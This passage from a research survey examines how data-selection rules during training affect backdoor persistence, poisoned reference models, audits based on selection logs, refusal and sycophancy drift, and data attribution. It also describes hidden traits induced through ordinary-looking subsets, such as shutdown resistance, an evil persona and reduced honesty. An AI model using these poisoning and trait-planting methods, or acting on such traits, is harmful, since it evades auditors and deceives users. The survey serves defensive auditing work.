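Once a network has learned a backdoor, a highest-loss rule may skip the poisoned examples, which might slowly undo the damage. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. But as the network forgets the trigger, its loss on the poisoned examples rises, and the rule would select them again. Over many epochs, online selection might preserve a backdoor by retraining the network on the poisoned examples whenever the backdoor weakened.

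Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when those examples made up a large part of a batch, possibly because learning depends on the number of separate updates. A selection rule that puts the poisoned examples in a few batches might therefore make each one less effective.

Shaping records to get a particular score is harder when the score changes during training. Once the model has learned from the first poisoned records, similar ones become easier to predict and may drop in the ranking. But the supplier may not need to know the exact model, since records that Ren and colleagues shaped with an 8-billion-parameter model were still enriched about sevenfold when used against a 32-billion-parameter model. The closest tested case is active learning. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly selected the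 images that the current model was least certain about and reached attack success rates of up to 94% with 0.5–1% of the pool poisoned.

### If the reference model's data is poisoned

Learnability scores should resist simple backdoors better than selection by loss, provided the reference model is clean. A clean reference model hasn't learned the trigger, so the score screens out mislabeled poisoned examples as it does other mislabeled examples. If the reference model has learned the same backdoor, the effect reverses, as it does when the holdout labels contain a systematic mistake. The losses in this table are illustrative.

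| Example | Current model's loss | Clean reference: loss, score | Poisoned reference: loss, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Poisoned, wrong label | 4.5 | 4.4, 0.1 | 0.1, 4.4 |
| Poisoned, correct label | 1.0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 |

With a poisoned reference model, the example with the trigger and the wrong label moves from last to first in the ranking. The last row is a problem even with a clean reference model, because some attacks add a trigger to pictures but keep their correct labels, which the reference model predicts easily.

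If developers split a poisoned pool at random into training and holdout data, both parts will contain poisoned examples. If 5% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, a reference model trained on half of it is trained on about 1,250 poisoned images. A reference model trained on a smaller holdout set might not learn the backdoor. If a text pool contains 1,000 poisoned documents and a tenth of the pool goes to the reference model, that model is trained on about 100 of them, which was too few to implant the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The reference model would then give the 900 left in the training data a high loss, and the selection rule would tend to reject them.

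Checking the holdout data by hand may not keep poisoned examples out. According to *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), most defences against poisoning assume access to a clean set of examples, and their success depends heavily on keeping poison out of that set. People who tried to pick clean images from a poisoned dataset missed many of the poisoned ones. It is probably safer to collect the holdout data from a source that the suppliers of the training pool can't influence, but the reference model then has to predict data that may differ from the data it was trained on.

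A reference model that has learned a backdoor can still be useful to a defender who knows the backdoor is there. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), also by Zhao and Wressnegger, trains such a model deliberately. The method starts with a network trained on all the data, keeps the half of the examples with the lowest losses, and makes the network unlearn the other half, which is mostly clean. This strengthens the backdoor relative to everything else the network has learned, so the examples with the lowest losses are then overwhelmingly poisoned, and the defender can remove them before training the final model. A learnability rule that used the same network as its reference would rank those examples highest.

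## Auditing what a selectively trained model has learned

An auditor looking for poison, wrong labels or neglected groups will usually start with the data pool, meaning all the examples that training could draw on. If the developer used selection, the pool doesn't show what the model trained on:

1. An example changes the model directly only if it enters an update.
2. A selection rule gives some examples a better chance of entering an update than others.
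3. These chances differ between the categories that an auditor cares about.
4. The chances depend on the scoring rule and on the model's state at each step, and the pool records neither.

The first two premises and the last follow from how selection works, although inverse-probability weights can cancel the effect of the unequal chances on average. The third is empirical and doesn't hold for every category. For example, selection by pass rate strongly favoured coin-flip problems, but the selector DEITA left the share of poisoned refusal records almost unchanged. The pool may therefore resemble the training data, but an auditor who has only the pool can't tell whether it does.

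The budget caps the enrichment factor, so the pool's composition still limits each category's share of the selected data. A category that makes up 2% of the pool can make up at most 4% of the selected data at a budget of 50%, and at most 20% at a budget of 10%. It could also be missing altogether. Inspecting the pool is therefore most useful for ruling things out, since the model can't have trained on an example that wasn't in the pool.

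### The effective training distribution

Add up how often each example entered an update, counting any weight it carried, and divide by the total for all examples. The result, *q*ᵢ, is example *i*'s share of training, and the shares together form the effective training distribution. Zeng and colleagues write it as the pool reweighted by selection:

*q*ᵢ = (1/*N*) · *r*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of examples in the pool and *r*ᵢ shows how many times its fair share an example received. Averaging *r*ᵢ over a category gives its enrichment factor for the whole run. Suppose that training used four examples 3, 1, 0 and 0 times. Their values of *r*ᵢ are 3, 1, 0 and 0. A category containing the first and third examples has an enrichment factor of 1.5, because it has half the pool and three quarters of the updates.

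Reconstructing this distribution requires a selection log:

| Entry in the log | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Step number and identifier of every candidate, including rejected ones | Find each category's share of the candidates |
| Whether the rule kept the candidate, and with what weight | Compute the effective training distribution |
| Length in tokens | Measure shares of text as well as shares of examples |
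| Score and cut-off, or selection probability and random seed | See how narrowly an example got in, and repeat the choice |
| Version of the model that computed the score | Recompute scores to check the log |
| Version of the reference model and a list of its training data | Look for blind spots, wrong labels or poison there |

The first two entries are enough to calculate the enrichment factor. The others help show why a category was over- or under-selected and whether the log is accurate. If an auditor loads a saved version of the model and rescores a random sample of candidates, the new scores should match the log up to rounding.

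A log of selection decisions takes little storage, so its size is a weak reason not to keep one. If a billion documents are each scored once, storing an 8-byte identifier, a 4-byte score and a 1-byte decision for each takes 13 gigabytes. That is less than one saved copy of a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter.

### A dialect with an enrichment factor of 0.45

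Suppose that texts in a certain dialect make up 2% of a pool of 1,000,000 examples and 0.9% of the 100,000 logged as used. The enrichment factor is 0.9/2 = 0.45. The model trained on 900 dialect texts, while a random selection of the same size would have included about 2,000. A dialect text had a 4.5% chance of selection, compared with 10.1% for any other text. Random selection would rarely miss 2,000 by more than about 100, so the auditor can conclude that the rule under-selected the dialect.

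The auditor can't conclude that the model handles the dialect badly, because a rule based on loss skips texts that the model already predicts well, and 900 texts may have been enough. The average also hides the timing. An enrichment factor of 2 in the first tenth of the run and 0.28 afterwards would still average about 0.45, probably because the model learned the dialect early. A factor near 0.45 throughout, combined with a high reference-model loss on the dialect, would instead suggest that the rule passed over dialect texts because the reference model predicts them poorly. To find out whether selection hurt the model's performance on the dialect, the auditor has to test the model on it, preferably alongside a model trained on a random selection of the same size.

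The figure of 0.45 also depends on how well the auditor can recognise the dialect. Zeng and colleagues correct for a classifier's mistakes with the formula

true share = (observed share − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*),

where *f* is the fraction of other texts that the classifier wrongly flags and *m* the fraction of genuine ones it misses. With *f* = 0.5% and *m* = 20%, the true shares are 1.9% of the pool and 0.5% of the selected data, so the enrichment factor is 0.27. Missed texts make no difference to it, because both shares have the same denominator. False alarms matter a great deal when the category is rare. The correction assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes on selected and rejected texts, which is doubtful if the rule favours unusual ones.

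### Similar accuracy, different behaviour

Zeng and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether enrichment predicts behaviour. They fine-tuned an instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, and kept the settings and number of updates the same for every selector. The quality-based selector ranked responses by an external score for qualities such as clarity and completeness, and the diversity-based one was designed to cover many topics. The fifth selector, their own Alignment-Aware Selection (AAS), starts from a score such as quality and subtracts a penalty when the selected data differs from the pool in features such as answer length and refusals.

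They set out to measure eight behaviours: helpfulness, refusal of harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, answer length, truthfulness, sycophancy, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and calibration. The table gives task accuracy and five of these behaviours when each selector kept 10% of the pool's tokens. All figures are percentages except answer length.

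| Selector | Task accuracy | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Tokens per answer | Truthful answers | Sycophantic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 184 | 42.1 | 24.7 |
| Highest loss | 70.8 | 76.9 | 11.3 | 202 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1 | 14.4 | 207 | 42.8 | 26.8 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3 | 10.4 | 189 | 42.6 | 25.4 |
| AAS | 71.4 | 81.9 | 10.5 | 190 | 42.9 | 25.2 |

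Selection by loss and by quality gave task accuracies 0.8 points apart, but the quality-based model refused harmful requests 8.2 points more often. The loss-based model complied with more harmful requests than the random baseline and refused more harmless ones. The quality-based and AAS-based models show most clearly that accuracy doesn't determine behaviour. Their accuracies differ by only 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs, yet the quality-based model refused harmless requests 3.9 points more often and wrote longer answers.

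The next table compares what each selector over-represented with how the model changed. Each cell gives a feature's enrichment factor in the selected data, followed by the change in the matching behaviour relative to random selection.

| Feature and behaviour | Highest loss | Quality | Diversity | AAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers; tokens per answer | 1.42, +18 | 1.68, +23 | 1.07, +5 | 1.12, +6 |
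| Agreement with the user's premise; sycophantic errors | 1.31, +3.8 | 1.22, +2.1 | 1.06, +0.7 | 1.04, +0.5 |
| Refusals; refuses harmless requests | 1.25, +1.7 | 1.47, +4.8 | 1.03, +0.8 | 1.05, +0.9 |
| Refusals; refuses harmful requests | 1.25, −4.3 | 1.47, +3.9 | 1.03, +1.1 | 1.05, +0.7 |

Enrichment predicts the direction of the change in 15 of the 16 cells. In the first three rows, it also ranks the four selectors correctly. This is a strong result for such a simple measure, but there are only four selectors, and the researchers compared features with behaviours they had chosen to match.

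The exception is serious for a safety audit. Selection by loss raised the share of refusals in the training data by a quarter, but the model then refused fewer harmful requests. A likely reason is that the "refusals" category combines refusals of dangerous requests with refusals of harmless ones, and a rule that favours surprising examples may have picked mostly the second kind. An auditor who counted the two separately might have predicted the problem.

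Zeng and colleagues' theory has the same weak point. They show that, for one small training step, the change in behaviour is at most a sum over categories, where each term multiplies how much selection shifted the category's share by how strongly an average member of it pulls on the parameters. This assumes that members of a category pull in similar directions. Even when they do, the bound limits only the size of the change and doesn't predict its direction.

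Adjusting the mixture helped mainly with the features that the researchers adjusted. The model trained with the quality-based selector wrote answers about 12% longer than the random baseline's. Balancing topics reduced this excess only to about 11%, while balancing style reduced it to about 4%. AAS balances topic, style and refusals together, but it can't protect a behaviour for which nobody has labelled the data.

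Zeng and colleagues also combine all the changes into one drift score. They measure each change in units of the variation between random runs, so the loss-based model's score of 0.42 would mean that all its changes together were smaller than that variation. This is hard to reconcile with the changes in the table, so the separate behaviours are a better guide. The score may still be usable for comparing budgets. For selection by loss, it fell from 0.57 at a budget of 1% to 0.29 at 25%, as expected if a looser rule changes the mixture less.

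### Effects on later stages of fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model in several stages, for example on general instructions, then mathematics, then code. *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) compares selectors over five such stages, ending with reasoning and safety, at a budget of 25%. In the table, "next-stage learning" summarises how well the model does early in the following stage, and "forgetting" is the average drop from the best earlier score on previous stages.

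| Selector | Current stage | Next-stage learning | Forgetting | Shifted test data | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 54.0 | 49.8 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 48.1 | 43.2 |
| Gradient | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 46.5 | 41.7 |
| Quality | 61.1 | 0.57 | 7.5 | 50.2 | 44.9 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| Utility and diversity | 62.0 | 0.62 | 5.5 | 55.0 | 49.4 |
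| LHAS | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 | 58.2 | 53.1 |

Gradient-based selection was best on the current stage and worst on every other measure, and selection by loss was close behind. Both drew on a narrow range of skills. The entropy of the selected examples across skill clusters was 1.92 for random selection and 1.28 for selection by loss. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to about 6.8 and 3.6 equally common skills. LHAS, the study's own selector, rewards examples that cover neglected skills or resemble a small sample of possible future tasks, and penalises repeated use of the same skill.

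Their explanation is that a good score on the current stage is a poor guide to an update's other effects on the model. Two updates can each lower the current loss by 0.2 while one lowers the next task's loss by 0.1 and the other raises it by 0.1. They found the most damage when consecutive stages had little in common, such as mathematics followed by code or safety. Selection by loss could even help when the stages were similar.

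These numbers are preliminary. The paper describes the model only as an open one with about 8 billion parameters, and it lists datasets that could be used in each stage without specifying which ones were. The mechanism is plausible, though, so an auditor should ask for logs of the earlier stages as well as the last, because selection in an earlier stage shapes the model that scores later candidates.

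### Tracing behaviour to individual examples

An enrichment factor describes a whole category, but an auditor investigating a particular output, such as a false statement, would want to know which examples caused it. This is a question of data attribution, which *MAGIC* (2025) defines as predicting how a model's behaviour changes with the choice of training data. According to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), the standard for judging a method is to remove some examples, retrain the model with the same procedure and measure the change in its loss on a test example. Retraining a large model for every example takes far too much compute, so researchers use approximations.

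Influence functions estimate what would happen if one of *n* training examples disappeared and training settled at a slightly different minimum. The estimated rise in the test loss is

(1/*n*) · *g*_test · *H*⁻¹ *g*,

where *g*_test and *g* are the gradients of the loss on the test example and the training example, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions after this adjustment for curvature, the training example helped.

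TRAK does a related calculation with less computation. It treats the network as a logistic regression on compressed gradients, applies the known formula for influence in logistic regression, and averages over several models. It still requires training about 20 models, according to *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026).

In-run Data Shapley needs only one training run. The Shapley value comes from game theory and divides a group's total gain among its members according to how much each adds to every possible subgroup. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, apply it to each update separately. For a small step with learning rate η, an example's contribution to the change in validation loss is approximately

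−η · (gradient on the validation example · gradient on the training example).

The example's total is the sum of this over all the updates that included it. With a learning rate of 0.01 and products of 5, 2 and −1 in three updates, the example lowered the validation loss by 0.06. On the language model GPT-2, the approximated loss change in a step was generally within 10% of the actual change. Wang and colleagues also found that about 16% of the Pile, a large text collection that had already been filtered several times, had negative value, and that removing those parts improved training.

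The method requires the validation data to be available before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out, so an auditor can't ask a new question afterwards without saved versions of the model. The original version also applies only to plain gradient descent, but *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends it to Adam, a more common optimiser.

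The calculation has a more basic limit when a model is trained with selection. It covers only the examples used in each update, so a rejected example contributes exactly zero. That correctly describes the updates, but training might still have gone differently without the example.

### Four examples and three deletions

Suppose a batch has four candidates, and that their effects on the test loss simply add up:

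| Example | Current loss | Change in test loss if the model trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| B | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| C | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 |

If a batch contains examples A, B and C, and the rule keeps the two with the highest losses, the model might train on A and B, and the test loss might fall by 0.4. In-run attribution credits A with 0.3 of this, which suggests that the model would have done worse without it. But if A had not been in the batch, the rule would have kept B and C, and the test loss would have fallen by 0.5. Including A made the improvement 0.1 smaller because A took C's place.

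A rejected example can also affect what the model learns. Suppose the rule instead keeps every example whose loss is above the batch average. The average is 1.85, so the rule again keeps A and B. Without D, the average is 2.33, and the rule keeps only A. Deleting D therefore stops the model from training on B, even though the model never trained on D. Selective-Backprop can produce the same effect because it compares each loss with those of recent examples, including rejected ones.

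The third route is through the reference model. Suppose that model trained on a copy of D and learned from it to predict C. The reference losses are 2.5 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D, so the learnability scores are 0.5, 1.6, 1.5 and 0.3, and the rule keeps B and C. If the reference model had trained without D, its loss on C might be 1.5. C's score would then fall to 0.3, and the rule would keep A instead of C.

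| Rule | Deleted example | Selected before → after | Expected change in test loss from the log alone | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two highest losses | A | A, B → B, C | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Above-average loss | D | A, B → A | 0 | +0.1 |
| Two highest learnability scores | D, from the reference model's data too | B, C → A, B | 0 | +0.1 |

Near-duplicates also make harmful examples harder to identify by deleting one at a time. If a pool contains two copies of a harmful example and the rule selects only one, deleting either copy still leaves the other to be selected, so each appears harmless. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* warns that ranking examples one at a time ignores such interactions even in ordinary training, and selection adds another source of them.

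### Attribution when later data responds

Deleting examples from one batch also changes the model, and with it the scores in every later batch. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) studies this problem for systems whose later data depends on what they have already learned, such as those trained by reinforcement learning. Rege distinguishes replay, which cancels an example's update and keeps all later data as it was, from intervention, which cancels the same update but lets the altered model influence which data comes next. The two have the same effect when the data is fixed. Otherwise, the effect of an intervention equals the average replay effect plus a correction for the change in later data.

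Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs, using a learner that chooses twice between two options with uncertain rewards. If it first tries the worse option and gets nothing, replay may suggest that it would have ended up better without this experience. But the failure pushed it towards the better option on its second try, so the learner would have done worse without that failure. Rege also proves that, in general, no amount of replaying fixed data can recover the effect of an intervention, because replay contains no information about how the later data would have changed.

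Logs can be enough if the learner affects later data only through choices whose probabilities are known. Rege doesn't discuss batch selection, but the condition seems to fit it well when candidates arrive from a fixed pool in an order that doesn't depend on the model. An auditor could then reweight the logged run by how much more or less likely each choice would have been under the altered model. But every choice the altered model might make must have been possible in the original run. Random selection can meet this requirement, but a highest-loss cut-off can't, because it gives every other choice a probability of zero. The weights also multiply over time. If 1,000 successive choices each become 1% more likely, their combined weight is about 21,000, which would make the estimate very unstable.

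Restarting training from a saved model and letting the selection rule choose data again is probably more practical. This requires the random seeds and all the candidates, including the rejected ones. Rege's results suggest that the work can be limited by letting the choice of data change for a certain number of rounds and then holding it fixed. The only error comes from ignoring how the choice would have changed in later rounds, and Rege derives a bound on this error.

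Even this doesn't cover all the effects in the four-example case. Rege's intervention cancels the update from an example that has already arrived, so A would keep its place in the batch and D would still count towards the average. To measure those effects, the auditor has to delete the example before the rule scores the batch and, for the third case, also retrain the reference model.

### Traits that no single example shows

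An auditor who reads the selected examples instead of using attribution can miss what those examples teach in combination. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) selected subsets of ordinary preference data that gave models specific traits. One subset made a model answer in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. Other subsets made models favor a particular animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler.

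Their method, logit-linear selection, starts with a model instructed to show the trait, for example by always answering in Spanish. Each response gets the score

log P(response | prompt, instruction) − log P(response | prompt),

which shows how much more likely the instruction makes the response. For a preference pair, the method subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred one's and keeps the pairs with the highest results.

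Most of these pairs have no visible connection to the trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect by treating responses and instructions as vectors whose inner product approximates the log-probability. Almost any response then has a slight positive or negative correlation with the trait, and thousands of slight positive correlations add up. If each selected pair leaned towards the trait by 0.02 standard deviations, nobody could notice it in one pair, but over 25,000 pairs the average lean would be about three times its standard error.

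Enrichment factors would probably miss this, because the auditor has no category to count. The traits also carried over to other model families, so the effect isn't limited to the model that did the scoring. However, the researchers chose the score to produce a trait, and they didn't test whether selection by loss or learnability also produces traits by accident.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, offer a way to search for such traits without knowing what to look for. Their method, SALVE, has three steps:

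1. Keep the model fixed and learn a "soft prompt", a set of input vectors that makes the dataset's responses as likely as possible.
2. Ask the model to put this prompt into words.
3. Build up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions under which the data is most likely.

In one test, SALVE had only lists of numbers generated by a model that had been told to love a certain animal. The prompt it recovered named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven methods that didn't ask the model to put a learned prompt into words never named it. SALVE also recovered descriptions of the traits behind subsets that logit-linear selection had chosen for sycophancy or misalignment. Because the trait comes from the choice of examples, an auditor would need the selected subset, not just the full pool, to use SALVE this way.

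People are poor at spotting such effects by reading the training data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automatically created 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but lead to behaviours such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. In a test on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour induced by the data 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with hidden effects, so these figures don't show how common such effects are. They also note a case from real development, in which data on business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. An audit should therefore test the finished model's behaviour, and having an AI model read the selected data may also help.

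### Selection can reveal the data that guided it

A full selection log could expose private data. Developers sometimes use a sensitive collection, such as medical images, only to decide which public examples to train on. Wahdany and colleagues showed that the scores, the list of selected examples and the finished model can each reveal which items were in the sensitive collection, although the model never trained on those items.

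The leak is easiest to see when each public image's score is its similarity to the closest guiding image. Suppose a public image scores 0.8. If an attacker has a photograph with a similarity of 0.9 to that image, the photograph can't have been in the guiding collection, or the score would have been at least 0.9. If the similarity is exactly 0.8, the photograph was probably there. With millions of scores, the attacker can make millions of these comparisons. Even without scores, the researchers could use the list of selected examples to identify every guiding image that was the closest match for some public image.

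Attacking the finished model was harder because the attacker had to plant public images that the rule would select only if a particular guiding image was present, with captions that would leave a detectable trace in the model. With 100 satellite images as the guiding collection, the attack identified up to 21.4% of the members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. The researchers confirmed separately that planted images leave a trace. Then, instead of training a new model for each test, they counted an attack as successful if the rule selected the right planted images.

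Selection by TRAK scores averages over all members of the guiding collection, so it leaked less information from large collections, but small ones remained vulnerable. Adding calibrated noise to the selection process (differential privacy) reduced the leakage. With 1,000 guiding images and strong noise, the share of members identified at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 98.4% to 1.1% for similarity scores and from 100% to 1.7% for TRAK. Wahdany and colleagues largely leave to future work the question of how much the noise reduces model quality.

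They didn't test learnability scores, but the reference model's holdout data also guides selection. If that data is private, publishing every score could reveal information about it. A developer could instead give the full log to an auditor in confidence and publish only each category's totals. Totals for large categories should reveal much less, and they are enough to compute enrichment factors.

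### What disclosure rules cover

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The AI Office (2025), the EU body responsible for the summary's template, said in a presentation of its plans that the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed and should take account of trade secrets. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the required information a "common minimal baseline".

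Read literally, the Act's phrase "content used for training" seems to mean the data used in model updates rather than the whole pool of candidates. But it is unclear whether the phrase also covers candidates that the model scored and rejected, or a reference model's holdout data.

The summary would often look the same whether it described the whole pool or only the selected data. It gives an overview of the data and lists the main collections, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, an announcement republished by Malta's data protection authority. If selection keeps some of every collection, the list doesn't change. The template also lets providers give the amount of text as a range, and one range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A pool of 5 trillion tokens and a selection of 500 billion from it both fall in that range.

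A publisher can learn from a summary of this kind that a provider drew on its website, which is close to the rule's purpose of helping rightsholders enforce their rights. But speakers of the dialect could learn that their texts made up 2% of the pool and 0.9% of the updates only if the provider also published the selection budget and each main category's share before and after selection.
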